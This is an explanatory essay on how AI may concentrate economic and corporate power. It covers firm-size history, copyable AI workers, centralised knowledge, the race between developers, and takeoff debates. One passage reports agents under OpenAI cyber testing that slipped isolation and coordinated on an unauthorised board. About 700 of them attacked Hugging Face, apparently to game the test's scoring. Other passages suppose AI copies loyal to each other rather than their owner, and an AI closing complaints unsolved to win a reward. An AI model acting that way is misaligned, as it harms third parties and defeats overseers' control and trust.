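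The largest American corporations have owned a growing share of corporate assets for decades. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, worked out the sizes of corporations from tax statistics that begin in 1918. The top 1 per cent of corporations owned 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and now own 97 per cent. The share of the top 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent over the same period.

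Computers can't have started this trend. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms' share of assets rose from around 20 per cent in 1909 to over 50 per cent in the 1970s. After that, concentration rose faster in services, retail and wholesale. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Kwon and colleagues reported that concentration rose most in the industries and periods with heavy investment in research and IT. This suggests that earlier technology began the process in factories and computers extended it to shops and offices.

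The effect of IT on company size probably also changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that computers reduce both costs in Coase's theory of the firm, those of buying from outsiders and those of organising work inside. In the 1980s the reduction in the cost of buying from outsiders seems to have had the stronger effect. Later software put a firm's accounts, stock and staff records into one system, which made it cheaper to run many sites. Firms also needed years to reorganise their work around the new machines. In 2002 the pharmacy chain CVS found that a fault in the way it filled prescriptions was driving customers away. It built a corrected procedure into its software and installed this in 4,000 pharmacies, whereas an independent pharmacist could have made the same improvement in only one shop.

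*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor and others, 2020) describes a related process. Customers increasingly buy from the most productive firms in each industry, and these "superstar" firms need fewer workers for each dollar of sales. Their share of sales therefore rises faster than their share of jobs, and workers as a group receive a smaller share of total income.

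Superstar firms left less room for new ones. Firms less than five years old employed about 18 per cent of American workers in 1982 and 11 per cent in 2011, according to *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021). ProMarket reports that in retail, the average market share of the top four firms rose from 30 per cent in the 1990s to above 40 per cent in the 2010s.

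These figures do not prove that customers have less choice. When a national chain opens in a town with one shop, the chain grows nationally and the town's customers gain a second shop to choose from. Kwon and his co-authors also found no long-term rise in profits relative to sales. We might expect such a rise if large firms had gradually become monopolies.

Local managers lost some of their authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers then decided what each shop would stock. The United States still had many competing retailers, but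 branch managers had less say in how their shops ran.

### Workers that a company can copy

Dean Ball, who leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, expects AI to change the structure of firms as much as the railways did when they gave rise to the modern manager-run corporation. A pharmacy chain such as CVS can copy a procedure across its shops, but it has to find and train a pharmacist for each one. With labour-replacing AI, it could copy the pharmacist's skill as well.

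In the passage quoted in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, Patel lists copying and distillation (training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one) among the advantages. In his essay on automated firms, he imagines a company that copies its best engineer, or a whole team that has worked well together, as many times as it can afford. Today a company cannot copy an exceptional engineer, and a rival can hire her away.

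Copying also spreads the cost of training. A company would hesitate to spend $10 million educating one employee, but spending the same sum to train an AI worker comes to $10 per worker if the company can run a million copies. Each running copy needs processing power, so the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing hardware, even if someone else has a better idea.

Large organisations also work less well because their employees have aims of their own. A department head may hide bad news or ask for a bigger budget than she needs, so firms pay for audits, bonuses and layers of management. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered what would happen without this problem if software copies of human brains could do most human jobs. He argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the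 group. A member might accept deletion when its task was finished, or agree to be restored to an earlier version whose loyalty the group had already checked.

Shulman thought groups of copied brain emulations could be powerful enough to override human values, but could also make global problems that need cooperation easier to solve. Current AI systems are not copies of brains, but part of his argument still applies to them, because a company can start thousands of copies of one model and stop them when the work is done.

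Copies of the same software can still have different goals. A company might tell one copy to reduce the cost of a product and another to improve its quality, and the two could then disagree as human managers would. Copies could also be loyal to one another rather than to the company that runs them. To delegate cheaply, a company needs copies that share its owner's goals, which is harder to check than whether they share the same parameters.

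### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Suppose one firm employs 1,000 people to handle insurance claims and another runs 1,000 copies of an AI model that do the job equally well.

A firm that hires 1,000 people spends 20,000 hours on hiring if each recruit takes 20 hours of interviews and paperwork. If the recruits work at half speed for their first three months, the firm also loses 125 person-years of work. A firm staffed by 1,000 copies of an AI model spends a few weeks testing the model and can then start every copy on the same day, provided it has the hardware. If its workload falls by half in the summer, it can shut down 500 copies and restart them in the autumn.

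With one manager for every eight people, a firm with 1,000 human workers needs 125 managers, 16 more to manage them, two directors and a chief executive, or 144 supervisors in all. The AI firm doesn't have to motivate its copies or settle their quarrels, but it must check their work. If it rechecks 2 per cent of all claims, and a check takes as long as the original work, it needs the equivalent of 20 workers. A weakness that one copy shows on a test is probably present in all of them, so the firm learns more from each check than it would from checking one employee.

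A firm staffed by AI can spread a lesson faster than one staffed by people. Say one worker in a human firm of 1,000 discovers a reliable sign of fraud. If everyone who knows about it teaches one colleague a day, the number who know doubles daily, and it takes ten days to reach everyone. Some will forget or misunderstand it. The AI firm can add the lesson to the instructions that every copy of its model reads, and all of them have it within minutes. Some skills don't fit into written instructions, and the firm would then have to retrain the model, which takes longer but only has to happen once.

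The AI firm is better at all three, and its advantage grows with size. A human firm of 100,000 people needs more layers of management than a firm of 1,000, and information passes through more people. Adding copies of an AI adds much less of this work. Competition would therefore push towards bigger organisations, but we can't infer from this example how many would survive. If ten insurers can all rent the same model, each gains the same advantage over a human firm but no advantage over the other nine.

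The AI firm's mistakes would also tend to happen together. Suppose each worker has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. Among 1,000 people who err independently, about ten would misread it, and their colleagues would be likely to notice. If 1,000 identical copies all read the rule in the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them misreads it and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a firm can survive ten bad decisions more easily than a thousand. Real copies would fall in between, because they work on different cases and their answers include some randomness. The firm could use several different models to catch such errors, but it would then lose some of the savings from having identical workers.

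### Moving knowledge to headquarters

Hayek thought central planners would fail because useful knowledge stays with the people on the spot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari challenged this in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which treats democracies and dictatorships as two ways of processing information. Dictatorships did badly in the twentieth century because nobody could process everything that reached the centre. Harari argued that AI could make concentrating information an advantage, since machine learning tends to improve with more data. A government that forced all its citizens to share their DNA and medical records, for example, might do better medical research than one that protected their privacy.

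Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a mathematical model of a similar argument about companies. Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully describe, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they bargain over the income. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if the bargaining fails, so she can expect to keep more of what her effort adds and has more reason to put in that effort.

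The model divides the income by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join the business. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, and her effort is then worth only what she can make of it alone. In a sixth of them, she joins when headquarters is present but the other manager is not. In the remaining third, she joins last, and it makes no difference who owns what.

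Take the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café as 1. If headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them, the same effort is worth λ, which is at least 1. If the manager owns her café and works alone, it is worth α, which is between 0 and 1. Leaving out the third of cases in which ownership makes no difference, her reward for the extra effort is λ/6 when headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 when she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the larger reward when

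λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything, so if this condition holds, the whole business does better under central ownership. For example, if a manager working alone could achieve a fifth of what she achieves with headquarters (α = 0.2), the condition holds when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

In the model, Hayek's argument amounts to assuming that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot pass on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a second café unless the second manager takes part too, so the benefit of coordination no longer counts and local ownership is always better. But if AI can record what the manager knows, from sales data or from watching her work, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, and the condition above applies again.

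Headquarters may still receive more information than it can use. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K at a time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table shows how large λ must be in a chain of 100 cafés for this condition to guarantee that central ownership is better.

| Cafés that headquarters can handle | Managers who depend on headquarters (α = 0.2) | Managers who could do well alone (α = 0.8) |
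|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

When AI lets headquarters handle all 100 cafés instead of 20, the required λ falls by four-fifths. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

AI could also make local managers more independent of headquarters. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters often holds the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to market a product or run a supply chain, while the local work is already written down in the franchise manual. A restaurant owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and so might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local managers, but expect central control to prevail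 where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

They don't estimate λ or α for any real company, so the model can't settle this disagreement. The increase in headquarters' capacity matters more than the increase in the managers' independence only because of the numbers chosen for the table. The answer probably differs between industries. An airline has to coordinate its planes and crews, whereas a hairdresser gains little from coordinating with another across town.

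The model also assumes that people work harder when they own something. If AI replaced the café managers, it might not need ownership as an incentive, and one of the main reasons for local ownership would disappear. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that even machines would need some authority to act locally, because no plan covers every event and signals take time to travel. A drone in combat, for example, may have only milliseconds to react. Even if it sets its own flight path, it still serves whoever chose its target.

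### Cheaper trade between small firms

A company can use AI both to organise its own work and to buy from others. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and co-authors, examines markets in which AI agents search, negotiate and make contracts on people's behalf. A small manufacturer could ask its agent to contact 500 suppliers, compare their terms and draft a contract in an afternoon. If AI reduces the costs of buying from others more than the cost of organising work inside a company, Coase's theory implies that firms should shrink. Shahidi and his co-authors also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents can send unlimited offers at almost no cost.

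We don't know whether AI will do more to ease trade between companies or coordination within them. Agents from two companies can bargain quickly, but their owners still want different prices and have reasons to mislead each other. Copies of an AI inside one company may avoid that conflict. But an internal department with no competitors can stay bad for years, while a company that buys from outsiders can drop a bad supplier. Patel's essay acknowledges this problem. A very large automated firm could plan efficiently towards the wrong goal if customers and rivals no longer corrected it.

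The history of IT suggests that AI's effect on company size may change over time. Computers seem to have helped markets first and large organisations later, once firms had built systems that linked all their sites. If AI follows the same path, a wave of small companies in the first years would be weak evidence about the next twenty. This is only one precedent, and firms may reorganise faster when AI does some of the reorganising.

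Goldfarb thinks AI will spread quickly, as personal computers and phones did, and notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. He expects coordination and independence to coexist on platforms such as Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide millions of small sellers with payment systems, delivery and data analysis but let them decide what to sell. However, a seller on a platform has less independence than one who owns a shop, because the platform can raise its fees or promote its own products. Millions of businesses in such an economy could depend on two or three companies.

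The same reasoning might apply to governments. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggested that people give power to a central authority partly because they have had no other reliable way to cooperate. If AI agents could negotiate and enforce agreements among thousands of people, say over the use of a shared river, a state might need fewer powers. Someone would still have to act against people who ignored the agreements.

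### Knowledge that comes from acting

Several writers think central systems will never collect all the knowledge they need. Acemoglu (2023) quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and concludes that even a very powerful language model could not handle it. Drago notes that skills people can't easily put into words are rare in the internet text developers use for training. He adds that people resist being watched and planned for because they know they will lose power.

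The first part of this argument weakens as companies gather more data. A model can learn from recordings of people at work even if nobody writes down what they do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI does worse on rare cases, such as an unusual disease that appears in few medical records, but they expect this disadvantage to shrink. They also say that assuming lasting human superiority contradicts the premise of transformative AI.

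Knowledge that doesn't exist yet is harder to collect. An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human flourishing, argues that people's expectations shape the economy and change when a planner intervenes, so "there is no fixed economy waiting to be measured". Nobody knows whether people will eat at a strange new restaurant until someone opens it. A central AI could run its own experiments, probably more than any person could. But if that AI allocated all the money, an entrepreneur whose idea it rejected would have no other investor to try.

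One reader of the essay replied that people often launch start-ups after their employers ignore their ideas, and that AI might help large firms recognise such ideas earlier. Another compared a human body with an ant colony, noting that individual cells do most of the work locally in both, but that a body processes information far more centrally. Hayek's argument may rule out a planned world economy and still leave room for a society much more centralised than today's. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson made the same point in workshop slides in September 2025.

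This is a good reason to doubt that AI will produce one company that runs everything, but a poor defence of individual agency. Walmart needed to know only enough to make better decisions than its shop managers about what to stock, and it could ignore the rest of what they knew.

### Rulers who hear what they want

*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, rejects Harari's forecast for dictatorships. Autocrats already struggle to learn what their people think, because people hide their opinions to avoid punishment and officials cover up their failures. An AI system trained on what frightened people write online will wrongly indicate that they are content. If the ruler acts on its advice, he creates more misleading data, which reinforces the error. In democracies, elections, courts and newspapers can expose a government's mistakes.

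A dictatorship could survive this, because the ruler needs to find and stop his opponents to stay in power, and cameras can help with that even if nobody tells him the truth. He still needs honest reports to run a good economy or judge a foreign enemy, so the state could become better at repression and worse at almost everything else. That would be dangerous for its neighbours, since a ruler who overestimates his army is more likely to start a war, but his own citizens might have to wait a long time before he lost power because of his mistakes.

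Companies can deceive themselves as well. An AI system rewarded for satisfied customers may learn to close complaints without solving them, and its copies would do the same in every branch. In a competitive market, the firm then loses customers. The danger grows when fewer independent organisations exist to compare the firm with. Acemoglu worries that a large share of humanity could get its information from the same model. Even many separate companies and voters might then share the same errors.

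### Cooperation without an owner

Patel and Brynjolfsson both imagine an organisation with someone in charge. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that human-level general ability first appears in a network of narrower AI agents that trade skills with one another. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* describes a small version, in which one agent designs a piece of software while a second looks for security flaws and a third checks the law. In a larger version, agents with different owners would hire and rate each other, and no company would control the whole network.

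The essay compares this to a market, which achieves more than any of its members understands. The evidence on such groups is mixed so far. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which groups of language-model agents often did no better than one good agent, and sometimes did worse. A network with many members can still leave power concentrated. If most of the agents run on models from three companies, those companies could change the network's behaviour or shut much of it down.

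In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without anyone planning it. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

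The incident supports the claim that AI agents can coordinate quickly and with little effort. A human group of 700 would have needed leaders, meeting places and a lot of trust. The incident is weaker evidence for Shulman's superorganisms, because about 500 of the agents did not take part, and those that did were working on a similar task, so they may have cooperated because it was useful to each of them. All the agents belonged to one developer, so the incident doesn't show whether agents with competing owners would behave the same way.

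The attack that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July counts most against the assumption that an organisation's owner gains all the abilities its AI workers have together. Dean Ball, giving his own views and not OpenAI's, wrote that the agents built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither expected nor authorised. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its own technical report of August 2026.

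## The race between AI developers and whether a lead would grow

A company that can copy its AI workers improves its whole workforce whenever it improves its model. Its power therefore depends partly on how far its best model is ahead of its rivals' and for how long. In late 2026 the leading developers were only months apart. Some researchers think a lead of that size would become overwhelming once AI does most AI research, while others expect rivals to keep up by copying the leader.

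### First place in late 2026

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

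Companies held the lead for longer than their individual models did. In Epoch AI's dated list of record-setting models up to June 2026, nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company. In the other eight, OpenAI overtook one of its own models. OpenAI led for seven months in 2025 and for another six from that December, until Anthropic took over in June 2026. Several of the new models beat the previous record by less than the index's margin of error.

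By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first place with 169 points, three points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, and Google released three new models in the same month.

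Epoch AI found that every model to top the index since 2023 has come from the United States. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how far other models trail.

| Comparison | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | From 2023 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
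| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The practical lag may be longer than the table suggests. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, which makes it look more capable than it is. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The prices of AI models, which developers charge by the token (a fragment of a word), have fallen. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the model it replaced, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta sells a small model for repetitive work at $0.10 per million input tokens. A small business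 can therefore afford a capable model, though a cheap model cannot replace the best ones.

Computing hardware is much less evenly spread. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a developer has to keep buying chips to maintain its share.

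Developers have also begun to withhold their models' strongest hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and let selected partners use it to repair their systems before a public release. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A later version, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations it has verified. Only approved security customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

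These restrictions may protect software only briefly. When developers publish a fix for a flaw, attackers can study it before every user has installed it. Epoch tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Without human help, it turned published fixes into attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Epoch could not repeat this with Google's Chrome.

Short leads, cheap models and capable open-weight rivals suggest that AI capabilities are spreading, while the ownership of chips and the restrictions on cyber models suggest concentration. Both can be true, because outsiders may be able to use comparable models after a few months without being able to build the next one.

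### Who keeps the profits

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, wondered in December 2025 whether AI would become a vital business with low profit margins, like solar power or airlines. The economist Jason Furman described the leading edge of AI as fiercely competitive. If several companies sell nearly the same product, customers can switch between them and so get most of the benefit.

By April 2026 Smith was less sure. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he pointed out that AI coding agents had brought Anthropic and OpenAI large revenues, while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. He also thought the need for cybersecurity could protect the leaders' profits. If criminals attack a bank with the best available model, the bank needs one at least as good, whatever it costs. Trading, litigation, fraud prevention and advertising could work the same way. He feared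 that a few people might eventually control most of the economy's purchasing power.

An arms race makes customers spend more, but a developer keeps the extra money as profit only if customers cannot buy an equally good model elsewhere. Smith saw two dominant companies in April. By the autumn Google was close behind them, and in November Anthropic cut the price of its best model and charged no extra for Mythos 5.2. These prices fit the low-margin view better, although profits may still be high if the cost of running the models has fallen as fast as prices. Smith's fear would become much more realistic if one developer pulled so far ahead that a bank had only one adequate supplier.

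Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is uncomfortable with how much power AI companies have gained. He said this had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", in remarks that Gupta reported in February 2026.

### Local or widespread takeoff

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, debated whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because each improvement an AI made to its own program would make it better at making the next one. One project might then go from modest abilities to overwhelming ones before anyone else could react. He saw a precedent in human evolution, where fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually gave one species control of the planet.

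Hanson expected growth to accelerate across the whole economy instead. He thought that progress came from many small innovations, and that any one team would have to get most of them from others. A project that kept to itself would therefore fall behind projects that traded and shared. Farming and industry had each made economies grow much faster, but in both cases the new methods spread before their first users could take over the world.

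The evidence since then is mixed. The leading models need enormous data centres and supply chains that cross many countries, and several companies have stayed close together, as Hanson would have expected. But one general training method produced most of the models' abilities, and developers did not have to assemble them from thousands of specialised parts bought from one another, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. The main disagreement remains open because it is about a time when AI does the research itself.

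Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depended largely on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before the next project began. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

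In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He restated the argument in a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He suggested that over the last century, a small country with weapons 20 or perhaps 40 years ahead of everyone else's could have beaten a large one. If technology advanced 100 times faster than it does now, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of progress at today's pace.

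The four-year American lead in atomic bombs did not give the United States control of the world, but that lead was in only one weapon. Kokotajlo imagines a country that also has better factories, medicines, aircraft and computers. His example still assumes that the leader can build new equipment as fast as it can design it.

### Four months at ten times the speed

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies. The top developers have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and customers can use ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeably. Cotra argues that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in calendar time will become a much larger gap in capability.

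Suppose capability doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind. The leader is then one doubling ahead, so its advantage is a factor of 2. Now suppose progress becomes ten times faster for both, with a doubling every 12 days. If the follower is still four months behind on the same path, ten doublings separate them:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

This result assumes that the lag stays at four months. If copying also became ten times faster, the follower would trail by only 12 days, and the leader's advantage would stay at a factor of 2. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

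| Speed at which the follower catches up | Lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | About 1,000 times |
| 3 times faster | 40 days | About 10 times |
| 10 times faster | 12 days | 2 times |

The leader's advantage also depends on how long the fast period lasts. If it ended after two months because AI systems ran out of improvements to find, the advantage would peak at a factor of about 45. The follower would reach the same limit four months after the leader and close the gap, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

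A thousandfold advantage in capability may give a developer less than a thousandfold advantage in power. If capability means the length of task a model can complete, the leader's model can finish much longer projects, but it still has to wait for laboratory tests and deliveries. If capability means the number of AI researchers a company can run, many of them will duplicate one another's work.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

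*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive work. The computing power used to train leading models has risen about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms have given a further threefold gain each year, and improvements made after the main training have given perhaps another threefold. The paper argues that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will suddenly start growing at a rate closer to AI's, which is a reason to expect much faster progress.

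Part of this growth comes from buying more chips, which takes money and factories. To see whether better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips. Each time it makes its software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before.

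If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, twice as many researchers complete it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3, the one after that 2.25, and so on. All the doublings would fit within 16 months if nothing stopped the process, but some physical limit would stop it. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 4, 6 and 9 months, and progress slows unless the developer buys more chips. Experiments also need chips, so doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the amount of useful research.

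Nobody can measure this directly yet, because no laboratory runs without human researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI research depends on are also becoming harder to measure. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, which might be an early sign that AI is accelerating AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

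Epoch's test of AI models on its own work gives some evidence on the other side. The best models did well at programming and data analysis, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The models were weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, two skills an automated laboratory would need. They had one attempt at each task and no human help, so the results are weak evidence of how much they speed up researchers who work alongside them, but suggest that in October 2026 they could not yet run a research programme alone.

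### How one economy could outgrow the rest

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if machines could do both intellectual and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more of these machines, which would produce more output and better technology, so growth would speed up as the economy grew. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

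A simple version makes growth proportional to the square of output:

dY/dt = k × Y²

Here Y is output, t is time and k is a constant. If output starts at Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 1 and 0.5, with k equal to 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% |
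| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 99% |

If the larger economy takes ten years to double for the first time, it reaches ten times its original size after 18 years, when the smaller one has not yet doubled. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the larger economy would stay twice the size of the smaller.

The equation gives infinite output at time 1, so it must fail before then. It also assumes that the two economies don't trade or copy each other, and that each can make everything it needs. Davidson tests each of these assumptions.

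The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would behave like one larger economy and grow faster. Starting from 0.25 and 0.75, the equation gives the United States 0.36 and the rest of the world 7.5 at time 1.2. A country on its own therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined.

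Davidson thinks the leading AI country could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. They could restrict trade with authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with AI chips.

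However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Davidson supposes that if a country with more than half of world output suddenly stopped trading, output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and could then outgrow the others. It could also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get better terms.

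The members of a winning group would have reason to worry that some of them would later combine against the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, of whom 51 join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away, and people who share an ideology might trust one another enough to take the risk.

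An economic lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's energy would have a far larger economy than any confined to the planet. If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their output, a country with 90 per cent of world output would keep that share even after its rivals caught up in technology. Davidson is unsure whether the first country to reach those resources could take more than its proportional share.

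### Copying, suppliers and factories

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that rivals can copy the leader. Imitating something is easier than inventing it, which is one reason Japan and later China grew faster than the United States. An AI developer can learn a lot from a product that a rival is trying to sell. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power on each answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

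The leader's own companies would help spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and American AI would be worth more if it could direct them. Workers in a German factory might follow instructions from a superintelligent system built in California to build better robots. The factory would still be in Germany, where the government could tax it. To prevent this, the United States would have to forbid profitable sales that its AI companies were competing to make.

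In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo replied that copying happens at human speed. If one country progressed 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product, and it would be obsolete before they finished. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the people who knew the secrets.

Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues. Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that Germany could use American or Chinese AI to study American products, while Kokotajlo assumed that only one country had superintelligent AI, or that everyone else's was far worse. Davidson then conceded that reverse engineering might be too slow if the leader was six months into a very fast intelligence explosion and didn't sell its best models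 to anyone.

Whether a lead grows therefore depends largely on whether the leader sells access to its best AI. If two American companies are equally advanced, each will want foreign customers, and those customers can use the AI they buy to copy American technology. A company with no close rival can keep its best model for itself.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson suggested that ASML might demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-place developer instead. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hack it, hire its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the developer. These tactics seem more plausible for obtaining designs than finished machines. ASML could still bargain if building a new plant took longer than the lead lasted.

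Computing power limits small countries more severely. Kokotajlo first imagined Israel outgrowing the world from a six-month lead with 5 per cent of the world's chips. He withdrew the example while writing it because the United States, with more than ten times as many chips, would probably catch up quickly. He then assumed a lead that lasted six months regardless of chips, which he called unlikely. His reasoning implies that better ideas are not enough without sufficient computing power. The distribution of computing power in 2026 makes an American takeover of this kind easier to imagine than one by almost any other country.

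The pace of physical industry would limit even a leader with plenty of chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science most, and to help less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Davidson illustrates the effect on growth with a hypothetical company that has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months. It starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's factories and robots doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, they would be worth about $1.7 trillion.

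Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reached human level. He later decided that he should have considered the far more capable AI that would exist after an intelligence explosion, and that such AI made the company's success more plausible. He is still unsure whether factories could double in less than three months. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic robots within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent.

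Trade weakens the growth argument by raising the share of output a country needs, and dependence on suppliers weakens it by making separation costly, but a large bloc could overcome both. Copying is harder to stop because the leader's own companies profit from the sales that spread its technology. Slow factories help the follower most because they give it time to copy before the leader has built much.

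### Attack, defence and lag

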